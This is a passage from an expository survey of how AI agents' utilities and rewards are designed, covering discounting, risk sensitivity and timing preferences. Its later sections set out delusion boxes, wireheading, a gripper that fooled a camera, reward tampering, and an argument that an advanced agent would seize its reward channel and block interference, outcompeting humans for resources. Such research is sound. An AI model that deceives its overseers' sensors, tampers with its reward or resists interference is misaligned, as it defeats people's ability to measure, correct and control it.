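Other causes can look like impatience too. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) compare how fast a reward grows with how fast the agent discounts it. The best time to take the reward is when its growth rate has fallen to the discount rate. Only the difference between the rates affects the choice, so an agent that discounts at 2% a day and whose food spoils at 3% a day behaves like one that discounts a durable good at 5% a day. An experimenter who ignores the spoilage will overestimate the agent's impatience.

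Dread can make people appear to discount future losses less than they do. If someone discounts at 5% a day but each day of waiting for a loss adds worry as bad as 2.5% of that loss, they appear to discount it at only 2.5% a day over short delays. If the dread outweighs the discounting, they prefer to get the loss over with. A utility function over histories can represent this by including the days spent worrying.

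The risk of death alone cannot explain measured discount rates. Tannira and Bettencourt report that it predicts rates 10 to 100 times lower than those of people and animals. Broken promises, spoilage and other risks might explain some of the difference, but so might real impatience. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that Sozou's account excludes impatience by assuming that the value of a delayed reward equals its expected value. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) combines the two kinds of explanation. It gives a promised reward a fixed chance of disappearing at each step and adds a term for the surprise the person expects along the way.

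Ortega and Tishby (2016), in *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices*, go further and derive discounting from an agent's model of the world. They simulated agents with models of different complexity playing a two-armed slot machine, and found that the type of model determined whether discounting was exponential (geometric) or hyperbolic. Their method, like Ortega and Braun's, treats more probable futures as more rewarding, so the result does not depend on how the agent works inside, but the method also cannot separate what an agent wants from what it expects.

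### Discounts that depend on the state

The weights can also depend on what happens during the interaction. Suppose a robot has a 20% chance of breaking down permanently each time it crosses a wet floor, and no chance of it elsewhere. Its designer can leave breakdowns out of the model and multiply all rewards after each crossing by 0.8. If the robot earns 1 at each of three steps, crossing at the first step gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and crossing at the second gives 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8.

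Martha White argued in 2017 that such discounts unify different kinds of task. If the discount is 0 wherever an episode ends and positive elsewhere, the same equations cover tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. Pitis argues for such discounts from axioms of rationality, which, like temporal γ-indifference, do not require the discount to be constant. A designer who wants a constant discount therefore needs another reason, such as a constant hazard or simpler calculations.

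These discounts are time consistent as long as they belong to the steps the agent passes through. After the robot has crossed the wet floor, the factor of 0.8 applies to every remaining plan, so it cannot change their order. Preferences can become inconsistent over time if the agent's current state sets the discount for its whole future. Suppose an agent discounts by 0.9 a day when it is fed and by 0.5 a day when it is hungry. On day 0 it is fed, so it plans to wait for the 100 coins. On day 10 it is hungry and values them at 100 × 0.5³ = 12.5, so it takes the 50. If the discount of 0.5 instead belonged to the hungry days, an agent that foresaw three of them would have chosen the 50 coins from the start.

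### The discount as a setting of the learner

A designer can build impatience into the environment by making later rewards smaller or less likely, and then use no discount. Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant because it allows more complex preferences about time than a list of weights does. They add that a separate discount lets the designer directly adjust how far ahead the agent looks. In reinforcement learning, designers often make this adjustment for convenience, and the best setting need not match how much they care about the future.

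*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates the discount γ that defines success from the discount g that the agent plans with. Saving computation is the only possible benefit of lowering g when the agent's model is perfect, but a lower g can also lead to better decisions when the agent has estimated the model from limited data.

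Errors in an agent's model matter more when the agent gives more weight to distant rewards. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that state is worth 100 on arrival, and with a factor of 0.5 it is worth 2. If the agent overestimates its chance of getting there on the next step by 0.05, it overestimates the value of trying by 4.95 with the higher factor and by 0.05 with the lower one. The larger error can easily outweigh a real difference in immediate rewards.

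Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its data. At g = 0, only the immediate rewards matter, so a single policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are (unless there are ties). As g rises, more policies could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, and the agent has more ways to choose wrongly. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number can rise from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. If the rewards are known and range from 0 to R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

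loss ≤ R(γ − g)/((1 − γ)(1 − g)) + (2R/(1 − g)²) × √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n))

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount g, and n is the number of observations for each action in each state. The first term is the loss from neglecting the future, which falls to zero as g approaches γ. The second term comes from errors in the model. It grows with g and shrinks with more data, so the best g is usually between 0 and γ and rises as data accumulate.

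To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount of 0.99. The agents estimated their models from 5 to 50 short runs. The best planning discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the number of runs. In a larger problem, where the agent had an accurate simulator but could sample only some of the possible futures, an intermediate planning depth worked best, and that depth increased with the number of samples. Planning to a fixed depth uses a constant horizon, which is what made Lattimore and Hutter's agent wait for ever. Lattimore and Hutter observe, however, that game-playing programs use fixed depths and seldom run into serious trouble, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

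The data in the random environments came from random actions, so the agents did not have to decide what to collect. An agent that gathers its own data may do worse with a short horizon, because the benefits of exploration come later. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a slot-machine arm that has a 20% chance of paying 1 on every pull and otherwise never pays. One pull reveals which kind it is. By their formula, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should try this arm if the safe alternative pays less than 0.71 per pull, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 should try it only if the alternative pays less than 0.33. So although a short horizon can protect an agent from its errors, it can also keep the agent from collecting the data it needs to correct them.

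Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, keep the agent's discount fixed and change the reward so that the agent needs less foresight. The "objective discount" is the one the agent learns with. The "subjective discount" is a property of the reward function, defined as the lowest discount for which the designer's target policy is optimal at that discount and at every discount from there up to the objective one. In practice, they also require the target policy's action in each state to beat the alternatives by at least 0.01.

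Their main test is a corridor of 60 states with the goal at the far end and an objective discount of 0.95. Moving the wrong way at the start wastes one step. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, its value at the start is about 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485, and wasting a step loses 5% of that, or 0.0024. This is below the 0.01 threshold, so the reward has no subjective discount. If each step instead gives a reward of −1, wasting a step adds another penalty with a discounted value of 0.0485. The margin stays above 0.01 until the discount falls to 0.9249, because 0.9249⁵⁹ is about 0.01.

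| Reward in the 60-state corridor | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal only | None |
| −1 per step | 0.9249 |
| −1 per step and 1 at the goal | 0.9238 |
| The same, with −0.7 at every third state | 0.9510 |
| The same, with subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal | 0.8232 |
| A separate reward for every state | 0.2128 |

Rewards with lower subjective discounts generally led to faster learning. The agent learned faster with rising subgoal rewards than with equal ones, and the equal ones were worse than no subgoal rewards. The subjective discount of the equal rewards is slightly above the objective discount of 0.95, so they do not allow a shorter horizon. However, a lower subjective discount is not always better. In a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount. In the corridor, a reward that differed for every state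 and left almost no margin between right and wrong actions also did much worse than the one in the table.

The method takes the target policy as an input, so it suits a designer who already knows the right behaviour and wants to teach it quickly. An agent that maximises the reward in the last row needs to look only a few steps ahead. An observer could not tell from its behaviour in the corridor whether its discount was 0.95 or 0.3.

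## Risk sensitivity

An agent that maximises its expected return ignores risk, so it is indifferent between five coins for certain and an even chance of nothing or ten. To make an agent sensitive to risk, a designer can apply a curved function to the return of each history and have the agent maximise the expected value of the result. The transformed return is still a utility over histories. Alternatively, the designer can judge a policy by a feature of its distribution of returns, such as the variance or the average of the worst cases. In general, no utility over histories ranks policies the same way as these measures.

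### Curved utility and the running total

Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total number of coins, so each extra coin adds less utility than the one before. The agent can take 5 coins for certain or accept an even chance of 0 or 12.

| Coins already held | Utility of taking 5 | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 10.25 | 10.29 |

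The gamble brings six coins on average. The agent refuses the gamble when it has fewer than four coins and accepts when it has more than four, so it has to know its total to choose well.

These preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but not temporal γ-indifference, because a step that brings 100 coins reverses the ranking of what comes next. As with the three-coin goal, showing the agent its total fixes this. The change in the square root of that total at each step is then a Markov reward. The agent doesn't need to remember the order in which it found the coins, so after two steps in the two rooms it has to distinguish only six totals rather than nine histories.

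### Why exponential utility needs no memory

Exponential utility is an exception. For a total of x coins and a risk-aversion coefficient β above 0, let u(x) = 1 − e^(−βx). If the agent already holds c coins, then

u(c + x) = u(c) + e^(−βc) × u(x)

The first term is the same whatever the agent does next, and multiplying u(x) by a positive number doesn't change which action is best. With β = 0.1, the gamble is worth the same as a certain 4.3 coins, however many coins the agent holds, so the agent always takes the certain 5 coins instead. With β = 0.05, the gamble is worth 5.1 coins, so the agent always accepts it.

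The equation has the same form as the Markov reward theorem. A step that brings r coins has a reward of 1 − e^(−βr) and a discount of e^(−βr). With β = 0.1, finding one coin gives a reward of 0.095 and multiplies all later rewards by 0.905. Aversion to risk in the number of coins therefore gives every history the same utility as a state-dependent discount on a different reward.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proved that there are no other exceptions of this kind. The result applies to dynamic programming over a fixed number of steps without discounting. The planner works backwards from the last step and, in each state, chooses the action with the best distribution of future returns, ignoring what the agent has already earned. If a measure varies continuously with the distribution, this procedure is guaranteed to optimise it only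 if the measure ranks distributions in the same way as the mean or an exponential utility, which may be risk-averse or risk-seeking.

The proof uses two requirements. First, because the next state is random, the planner mixes distributions, so the measure must satisfy independence. Together with continuity, independence implies that the measure ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function f. Second, because the planner ignores past earnings, adding c coins to every outcome must not change the ranking. Utility functions that give the same ranking can differ only in their zero and unit, so f(x + c) must equal a × f(x) + b, where a and b may depend on c. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this for every c. The theorem applies even to planners that track the whole distribution of future returns, as "distributional" reinforcement learning does.

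With exponential utility and a discount factor of γ, the agent's effective risk aversion after t steps is βγᵗ, because the rewards still to come count γᵗ times as much as they would have at the start. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent refuses the gamble at first but accepts it once six steps have passed. It therefore needs to know how many steps have passed, but it still doesn't need to know its total reward so far. This change is part of the agent's original plan. An agent that reset its risk aversion to 0.1 at each step would depart from that plan and be time inconsistent.

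In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) prove that agents with smooth, increasing utilities become risk-neutral in the long run under suitable discounting. For exponential utility, they also bound the loss from ignoring risk after a given date. In one example with rewards between 0 and 12 coins, an agent that ignores risk after 50 steps loses the equivalent of at most 0.005 coins.

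They illustrate how risk and time interact with a grid in which the agent can reach one of six targets. Most of the targets pay one of two equally likely amounts. The best target is different for each combination of risk aversion and discounting:

| Risk aversion β | Geometric discounting (γ = 0.8) | Hyperbolic discounting, 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 or 0 at step 3 | 40 or 0 at step 1 |
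| 0.5 | 40 or 10 at step 5 | 70 or 20 at step 9 |
| 1.5 | 20 for certain at step 7 | 40 or 30 at step 11 |

The hyperbolic weight halves between steps 1 and 3 but falls by only a third between steps 7 and 11, so the risk-neutral agent chooses an earlier gamble and the risk-averse agents wait longer for a safer one. An observer who sees an agent wait for a distant reward could easily mistake its risk aversion for patience.

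### Penalising variance

Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. Suppose the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent maximises its mean return minus k times the variance of the return.

| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − k/4 |
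| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 − k/4 |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − k |

Offsetting the first reward is best when k exceeds 2. The agent must remember the first reward to offset it, so a policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a failure of temporal γ-indifference and say that adding information to the state can overcome it. The axiom does fail. For two continuations with the same mean but different variances, it can hold only if γ(t) = 1. But if t brings one coin and γ(t) = 1, the axiom requires indifference between an even chance of 2 or 0 coins and a certain 1 coin, which differ in variance.

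This diagnosis is incomplete, because the variance penalty also violates independence. One coin for certain is better than none, but mixing each option in equal proportions with "no coins" can reverse this preference. The first mixture is an even chance of one coin or none, which scores ½ − k/4, and the second is no coins for certain, which scores 0. The second is better if k is above 2. A smaller penalty causes the same reversal with larger sums.

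The distinction matters because adding information to the state does not restore independence. After a first reward of 1, no uncertainty remains and a total of 2 is better than a total of 1, yet under the plan the agent refuses a second reward of 1. An agent that reconsidered at this point would take it. The only reason to refuse is that the first reward could have been 0, which did not happen. Offsetting is not optimal under any utility that increases with the total, because always taking 1 never gives a lower total and gives a higher one half the time.

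There is, however, a utility that reproduces this behaviour in a given environment. The variance is the smallest possible expected squared distance from a fixed number c, so

mean − k × variance = the largest value over c of E[x − k(x − c)²]

For any fixed c, the expression in brackets is an ordinary utility of the total x. If k is 4, the best policy has a mean of 1, so c = 1. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 then have utilities of −4, 1 and −2, so an agent that can see its total will offset the first reward. This is why the remedy of Bowling and colleagues works in their example.

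But c depends on the environment. If the first reward were always 5, there would be no variance to reduce, and the agent should take the extra coin. With c still at 1, a total of 5 has utility −59 and a total of 6 has utility −94, so the agent would refuse the coin.

### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return in the worst fraction τ of cases. Over three steps, in the worst quarter of cases, the robot gets 1.5 coins on average if it always enters B, and 3 if it always enters A. Unlike a variance penalty, CVaR never gives an agent a reason to refuse free coins.

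It still violates independence. With τ = ½, a single visit to A is worth 1 and a visit to B is worth 0, because B is empty half the time. Suppose the robot instead tosses a fair coin, receives three coins on heads and visits a room only on tails. If that room is A, the robot gets one or three coins with equal probability, and the worst half of cases gives 1. If it is B, the robot gets nothing with probability ¼ and three coins with probability ¾, so the worst half averages 1.5 and B is now better. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives the same counterexample with every return one lower.

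As with variance, one can find the best policy by searching over a target:

CVaR = the largest value over c of c − E[shortfall of x below c]/τ

For a fixed c, this is an ordinary expected utility, and an agent that tracks its total can maximise it. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott developed this method in 2011. Ávila Pires and colleagues combine it with planning over whole return distributions and prove that searching a fine enough grid of targets comes as close as desired to the best CVaR.

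Ignoring the total can lead to a policy that suits no clear objective. "Static" CVaR measures the risk of the total return from the start, while "nested" CVaR applies the measure again at every step. With τ = ½, always entering B has a static CVaR of 2.25 coins but a nested CVaR of 0, because the room is empty in the worst half of cases at every step. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites a proof by Lim and Malik that one popular family of methods learns policies that are optimal for neither version.

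A designer may also want an agent to seek risk. Ávila Pires and colleagues define an "optimistic" CVaR, the average over the best cases, for problems such as finding faster matrix multiplication algorithms, where one excellent algorithm is valuable and researchers can discard the bad ones. By this measure, with τ = ¼, always B is worth 7.5 coins and always A is worth 3.

### What a running total can and cannot provide

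Ávila Pires and colleagues call the running total the agent's "stock". If the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting, an agent that sees its stock can optimise any expected utility of the return. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) applies the same idea to accumulated costs.

The designer can also choose the initial stock, which lets one agent pursue different goals. Suppose the agent tries to finish with a stock as close to zero as possible, and each apple it collects adds 1. It will collect three apples if its stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this method to train a single agent to reach various requested scores in the video game Pong.

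With discounting, their agent divides its stock by γ after each step to keep past and future rewards on the same scale. This works if multiplying all returns by γ leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Square-root utility meets this condition, since √(γx) = √γ × √x, but exponential utility doesn't. A discounted agent with square-root utility therefore needs its stock but not the date. With exponential utility, it needs the date instead of its stock. Moghimi and colleagues cover both cases by giving the agent the date and its stock.

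In an endless interaction, the agent may again wait forever. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that their planning methods can produce this result if the utility depends only on whether the return is above zero and the agent can collect a reward of 1 at any step. However long the agent waits, collecting the discounted reward would still make the return positive. The methods' guarantees for endless interactions require a utility with bounded slope, which rules out a jump at zero.

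They also prove that no reward based on the stock can represent an objective that is not an expected utility. Variance and CVaR partly avoid this limit because each is the highest value in a family of expected utilities, so the designer can solve an ordinary problem for each target and keep the best result. If the objective is instead the lowest value in such a family, the family may have no member whose optimal policies all achieve the overall goal.

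Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, study objectives that depend on how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state. One of their examples rewards exploring whichever combination of features the agent explores least. In the simplest version, with two rooms A and B, the score is the smaller of the rooms' average shares of visits. As with the entropy of average visits, tossing a coin to decide whether to always visit A or always visit B scores better than either policy alone, and the goal cannot be turned into an expected utility, even with a running total or a complete memory. The score is the lower of two expected rewards, one for visiting A and one for visiting B, but under any weighted sum of these rewards, always visiting one of the rooms is an optimal policy.

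A limit on expected scratches has the same structure, with the penalty per scratch set at its worst value for each policy. Liu and colleagues' algorithms adjust the policy to raise expected utility and the utility function to lower it. They provably approach a point where small adjustments bring no improvement, but the policy at that point may not be the best one.

Some objectives that are not expected utilities are still easy to plan for. Suppose a designer considers every policy with a chance of ending in debt unacceptable and equally bad. The score then jumps when the chance of debt reaches zero, which cannot happen with an expected utility. But mixing acceptable outcomes never makes them unacceptable, and Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a planner that tracks the stock and the distribution of returns can optimise this objective over a fixed number of steps.

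### Preferring to know early

An agent can also care about when it learns the outcome of a gamble. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for such preferences. In the version that Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, presents, the value at each step comes from the value at the next. If the agent values consumption c in proportion to its amount, this value is

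Vₜ = cₜ + γφ⁻¹(E[φ(Vₜ₊₁)])

where the curved function φ expresses the agent's attitude to risk. Stanca gives an example in which the agent consumes 1 now, 5 at the next step, and then 10 or 0 depending on a fair coin. The agent learns how the coin landed either at the step when it consumes the 5, or one step later. Suppose γ = 1 and φ is the square root.

- If the news comes late, the chance of 10 or 0 is worth (½√10)² = 2.5, so the whole sequence is worth 1 + 5 + 2.5 = 8.5.
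- If the news comes early, the agent learns that it has either 15 or 5 still to come. This is worth (½√15 + ½√5)² = 9.33, so the whole sequence is worth 10.33.

The agent prefers early news because it then evaluates the gamble together with the 5, which makes the agent less averse to the risk. With an exponential φ and no discounting, neither the 5 nor the timing would make a difference. According to *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021), an agent with Kreps–Porteus preferences that do not depend on the past is indifferent to timing if and only if those preferences reduce to expected utility.

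The agent is sensitive to timing in this way, but it can plan backwards without remembering what it has consumed. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Marthe and colleagues, which is about measures of the return distribution. The early and late versions have the same return distribution, so no such measure can distinguish them. Kreps and Porteus (1979) analysed fixed-length decision problems with this kind of preference in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*.

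Stanca also compares a single toss that determines all future consumption with a separate toss for each period. Take two periods with 1 or 0 in each, and the same γ and φ:

| Gamble | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| One toss decides both periods | 0.50 |
| Two tosses, with both results known in the first period | 0.73 |
| Two tosses, with each result known in its own period | 0.65 |

The agent loses 0.08 by waiting for the second result, but it still prefers two tosses to one because two tosses make it less likely to end up with nothing. Stanca proves that agents that prefer early news at every discount factor dislike such persistent risks if and only if the relative risk aversion of φ never falls as outcomes improve.

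A utility function over histories cannot represent this preference, even by adding a bonus for early announcements. The timing of news is part of the history, since an observation that announces the result differs from a blank one. But suppose the last payment is certain to be 10. The agent learns nothing from an early announcement, and the sequence is worth 16 with or without it, so the two histories must have the same utility. The same applies if the last payment is certain to be 0. An even chance of 10 or 0 therefore has the same expected utility with or without the announcement, whereas its Kreps–Porteus value is 10.33 with the announcement and 8.5 without it. The preference violates independence over histories.

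If the designer fixes the agent's initial beliefs, a utility function over histories can reward an announcement for reducing the agent's uncertainty, as information gain does. This utility function represents a preference for receiving information, but it depends on those initial beliefs and need not match the Kreps–Porteus values for every policy.

Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, distinguish this "pure psychic preference" from the practical value of learning one's income early. Someone who knows next year's income can adjust this year's spending. As with curiosity, the test is therefore whether the agent will pay for news that cannot affect its choices. An agent that does is not maximising the expected value of any function of its consumption alone.

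## When the history misrepresents the world

In every example so far, when the robot observed three coins, there were three coins. But a history contains only the agent's actions and what reaches its sensors. Suppose the robot can also pull a lever. In one building the lever drops three coins into a tray, and in another it displays a picture of three coins on a screen. If the robot pulls the lever once and stops, its history is "lever, three" in both buildings. Every utility function over histories therefore gives the two outcomes the same number, although the designer gets three coins in one building and none in the other.

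### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model the extreme case with their delusion box, a device that lets the agent choose its own observations. One part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a program d, which the box applies to the world's output before the agent receives it. If the world produces oᵉ, the agent observes d(oᵉ), which at first equals oᵉ.

If the robot's utility is the number of coins it observes over three steps, it can make the box report three coins every time. It then scores 9 whichever room it is in, compared with an expected 4.5 for always entering B.

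The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and u(h) is the latest reward. It can set the box to report a reward of 1 for ever. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of such a box, and r̄ its expected reward per step if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), because no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

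P > 1/(2 − r̄)

This threshold is ⅔ if r̄ is ½, and 0.91 if r̄ is 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to raise P as far as necessary. The agent only has to falsify the reward, so it can still see everything else.

The goal-seeking agent has u(h) = 1 at the step when its observations first satisfy a goal and 0 at every other step, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the goal is to see the exit. The exit is ten steps away, but the box can show it after one step. Walking to the exit is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻¹, so the agent uses the box even if P is only slightly above 1/512. Unlike the first agent, it has to replace its view of the world.

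The prediction-seeking agent receives utility u(h) = 1 if it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. A box that always shows the agent the same observation makes prediction trivial. The agent makes fewer errors learning that the box exists than learning exactly what world lies behind it, so it can find the box and stop observing the world before understanding it.

The knowledge-seeking agent has u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments consistent with its history. This is one of the surprise-based utilities described earlier, but it counts only at one fixed distance into the future. The agent does best by ruling out as many environments as it can. It can predict its own program's output, so observations it has invented rule out nothing. Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box, and they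 conclude that knowledge-seeking may be the best basis for a general AI. But a detuned television could still hold the agent's attention, because the agent can't predict the pictures.

The second set-up lets the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case, the reinforcement-learning agent gets a reward of 1 for as long as its program is intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. The prediction-seeking agent faces a trade-off, because it must watch the world to avoid threats, but watching leads to prediction errors.

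### Utility defined on a model of the world

The history in these examples does include d, so a designer who knew which actions operated the box could give no credit for coins seen through it. The lever is harder, because the designer may not know what it does. Hibbard proposes that the agent should find out. It first infers the most probable model of its environment from its history:

q = arg max over models of P(h | q) × ρ(q)

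The model has internal states z, which may include things the agent can't see. The designer defines a utility u_q on these states, and the utility of the history is the expected value

u(h) = the sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs. He can't see them, but in his mental model they are in the kitchen, resting and reasonably happy. He wants them to be well, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would keep him from knowing how they are.

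In the simpler of his two examples, the agent can directly observe a variable, which we can picture as a lamp. The lamp keeps its state for four steps and is then switched on or off at random. At each step the agent guesses the lamp's next state. If it watches the lamp, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, an average of 0.875. If it always uses a delusion box, it can't see the lamp.

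| The agent scores 1 for correctly guessing | Average score if it watches | Average score if it always uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| What it will observe | 0.875 | 1 |
| The state of the lamp in its model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The second utility gives the agent a reason to keep watching only when it needs the information. Once it has seen the lamp's new state, it can use the box for the next three steps without losing anything. Hibbard acknowledges a similar limit for deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe.

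A model-based utility is still a utility over histories, because once the prior ρ and the inference rule are fixed, h determines the model, the probabilities of its states and therefore u(h). The history "lever, three" still has the same utility in both buildings, but the agent can now gain by finding out which building it is in.

How much the robot gains by checking depends on its inference rule. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the lever delivers real coins. It has one step left, but can first pay to check. If it averages over both possibilities, the lever is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 coins and room B is worth 1.5. After a check, it would use the lever if the coins were real and enter B if they were not, which is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4 coins. It should pay up to the difference of 0.6 coins to check. Under Hibbard's rule, the robot keeps only the most probable model, so it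 treats the coins as certainly real and pays nothing to check.

Hibbard proves that the agent won't replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, provided that its discount is constant, the environment can't access its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent keeps its utility function because it judges every change by that function. The proof applies equally to an agent whose utility depends on its observations, so such an agent would also keep its defective goal.

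### Specifying what to look for

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can supply the model. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. In the physical world, which lies in between, the designer can write a specification using text, images or measurements, and an algorithm looks for something in the learned model that matches it.

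The specification may match nothing, or several things. In Hibbard's other example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works only if there is exactly one such variable. A more realistic goal, "John Smith is healthy", requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching algorithm exists but does not give the details.

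The argument depends heavily on this assumption. A good model of the second building contains a screen, a picture of coins and a camera image of that picture. If the designer specifies coins with photographs, the picture on the screen may match them as well as real coins do, and then even an agent with a perfect model would pull the lever. The designer has to specify what distinguishes a coin from a picture of one, for example that one can pick it up and spend it. That is often possible for familiar objects but harder for wealth or happiness, which are also on Hibbard's list.

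Hibbard replies that the alternatives need prior knowledge too. To define a goal on observations, a designer must know which observations indicate success, and a reward signal is useful only if something in the environment already measures success correctly. This is a fair defence of model-based utility against those alternatives, but it does not show that designers can write adequate specifications. He gives two examples but no general proof that agents of this kind avoid self-delusion.

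### Imperceptible rewards

An agent may care about something it doesn't observe, even when nothing is deceiving it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She usually doesn't see the result.

One way to handle such a reward is to replace it with its expected value given the history. Kosoy shows that this leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged, so for an agent with fixed beliefs, a function of the history is enough to rank policies. But the replacement changes the agent's regret, which is how much less the agent gets on average than it could have got if it had known the environment from the start.

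Suppose there are two buttons. Pressing one helps a distant village and earns 1, pressing the other earns 0, and the agent never finds out which is which. The first step is worth ½ whatever the agent does. If each button is equally likely to be the right one and the discount factor is 0.9, every policy has an expected value of 5. An agent that knew the right button would get 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. If we replace the reward with its expected value given the history, every step is worth ½. An agent that knew the right button would then also score 5, and the regret would be zero. This function of the history still ranks policies correctly, but it doesn't show how much the agent loses by not knowing the right button.

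No amount of exploration helps here, because the two outcomes never produce different observations. Kosoy therefore restricts rewards to "instrumental states", each of which consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action. If the robot could try to pick up the coins, the two buildings are in different instrumental states after "lever, three", even though the robot's histories so far are identical. Rewards must also vary continuously with these probabilities, and the reward of a mixture of states must be the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such reward, there is an experiment that always ends and whose average result equals the reward when the experiment began.

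An agent may ruin an outcome by observing it. In one example, an agent tries to make paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but this sends the machinery out of control and ruins the paperclips. The agent should open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, then keep it closed while it makes paperclips that it can't see. An agent rewarded for seeing paperclips would have no reason to keep the shutter closed. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) study a related problem, in which an agent may have to ask a person or switch on a monitor to observe its reward.

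An agent whose rewards depend on instrumental states can care about anything it could check, but not about differences that none of its actions could reveal. A perfect and permanent illusion must therefore get the same reward as the real thing. The agent's death is a more practical problem. If the agent observes nothing after it dies, all deaths are the same instrumental state, so a bodyguard robot can't prefer a death that saves its client to one that doesn't. Kosoy notes that unrestricted rewards would allow this preference, but would remove any guarantee that the agent can learn. She tentatively suggests relying instead on an adviser who knows which sacrifices are worthwhile.

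### Scoring what the designer sees

A designer can instead apply the utility function to their own observations, as in the objective goals of Bowling and colleagues. For example, a designer who comes to collect the coins will see that there is only a screen. This helps whenever the designer has better sensors than the agent or more time to check.

But the designer's history can also be the same in two different worlds, and the agent's actions affect what the designer observes. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) cites a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. The gripper had turned the designer's camera into a delusion box. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes giving the reward function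 false inputs from changing the function itself. The gripper gave it false inputs, so protecting the function from changes would not have stopped the gripper.

The designer could also combine the two replies by inferring a model from everything they observe and scoring the model's states. To cheat, the agent would then have to make the designer's model wrong as well as the camera's image, which is harder but still possible.

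### Intervening on the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward even if the designer could measure success perfectly. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using an imaginary magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

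Everything the agent has observed fits both the "distal" hypothesis, that its reward is the number on the box, and the "proximal" hypothesis, that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. The best long-term plan is then to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody ever interferes. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy and leave none for growing food.

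The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the source of its reward.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises the value of information.
- It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
- Testing the hypotheses costs little.
- Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
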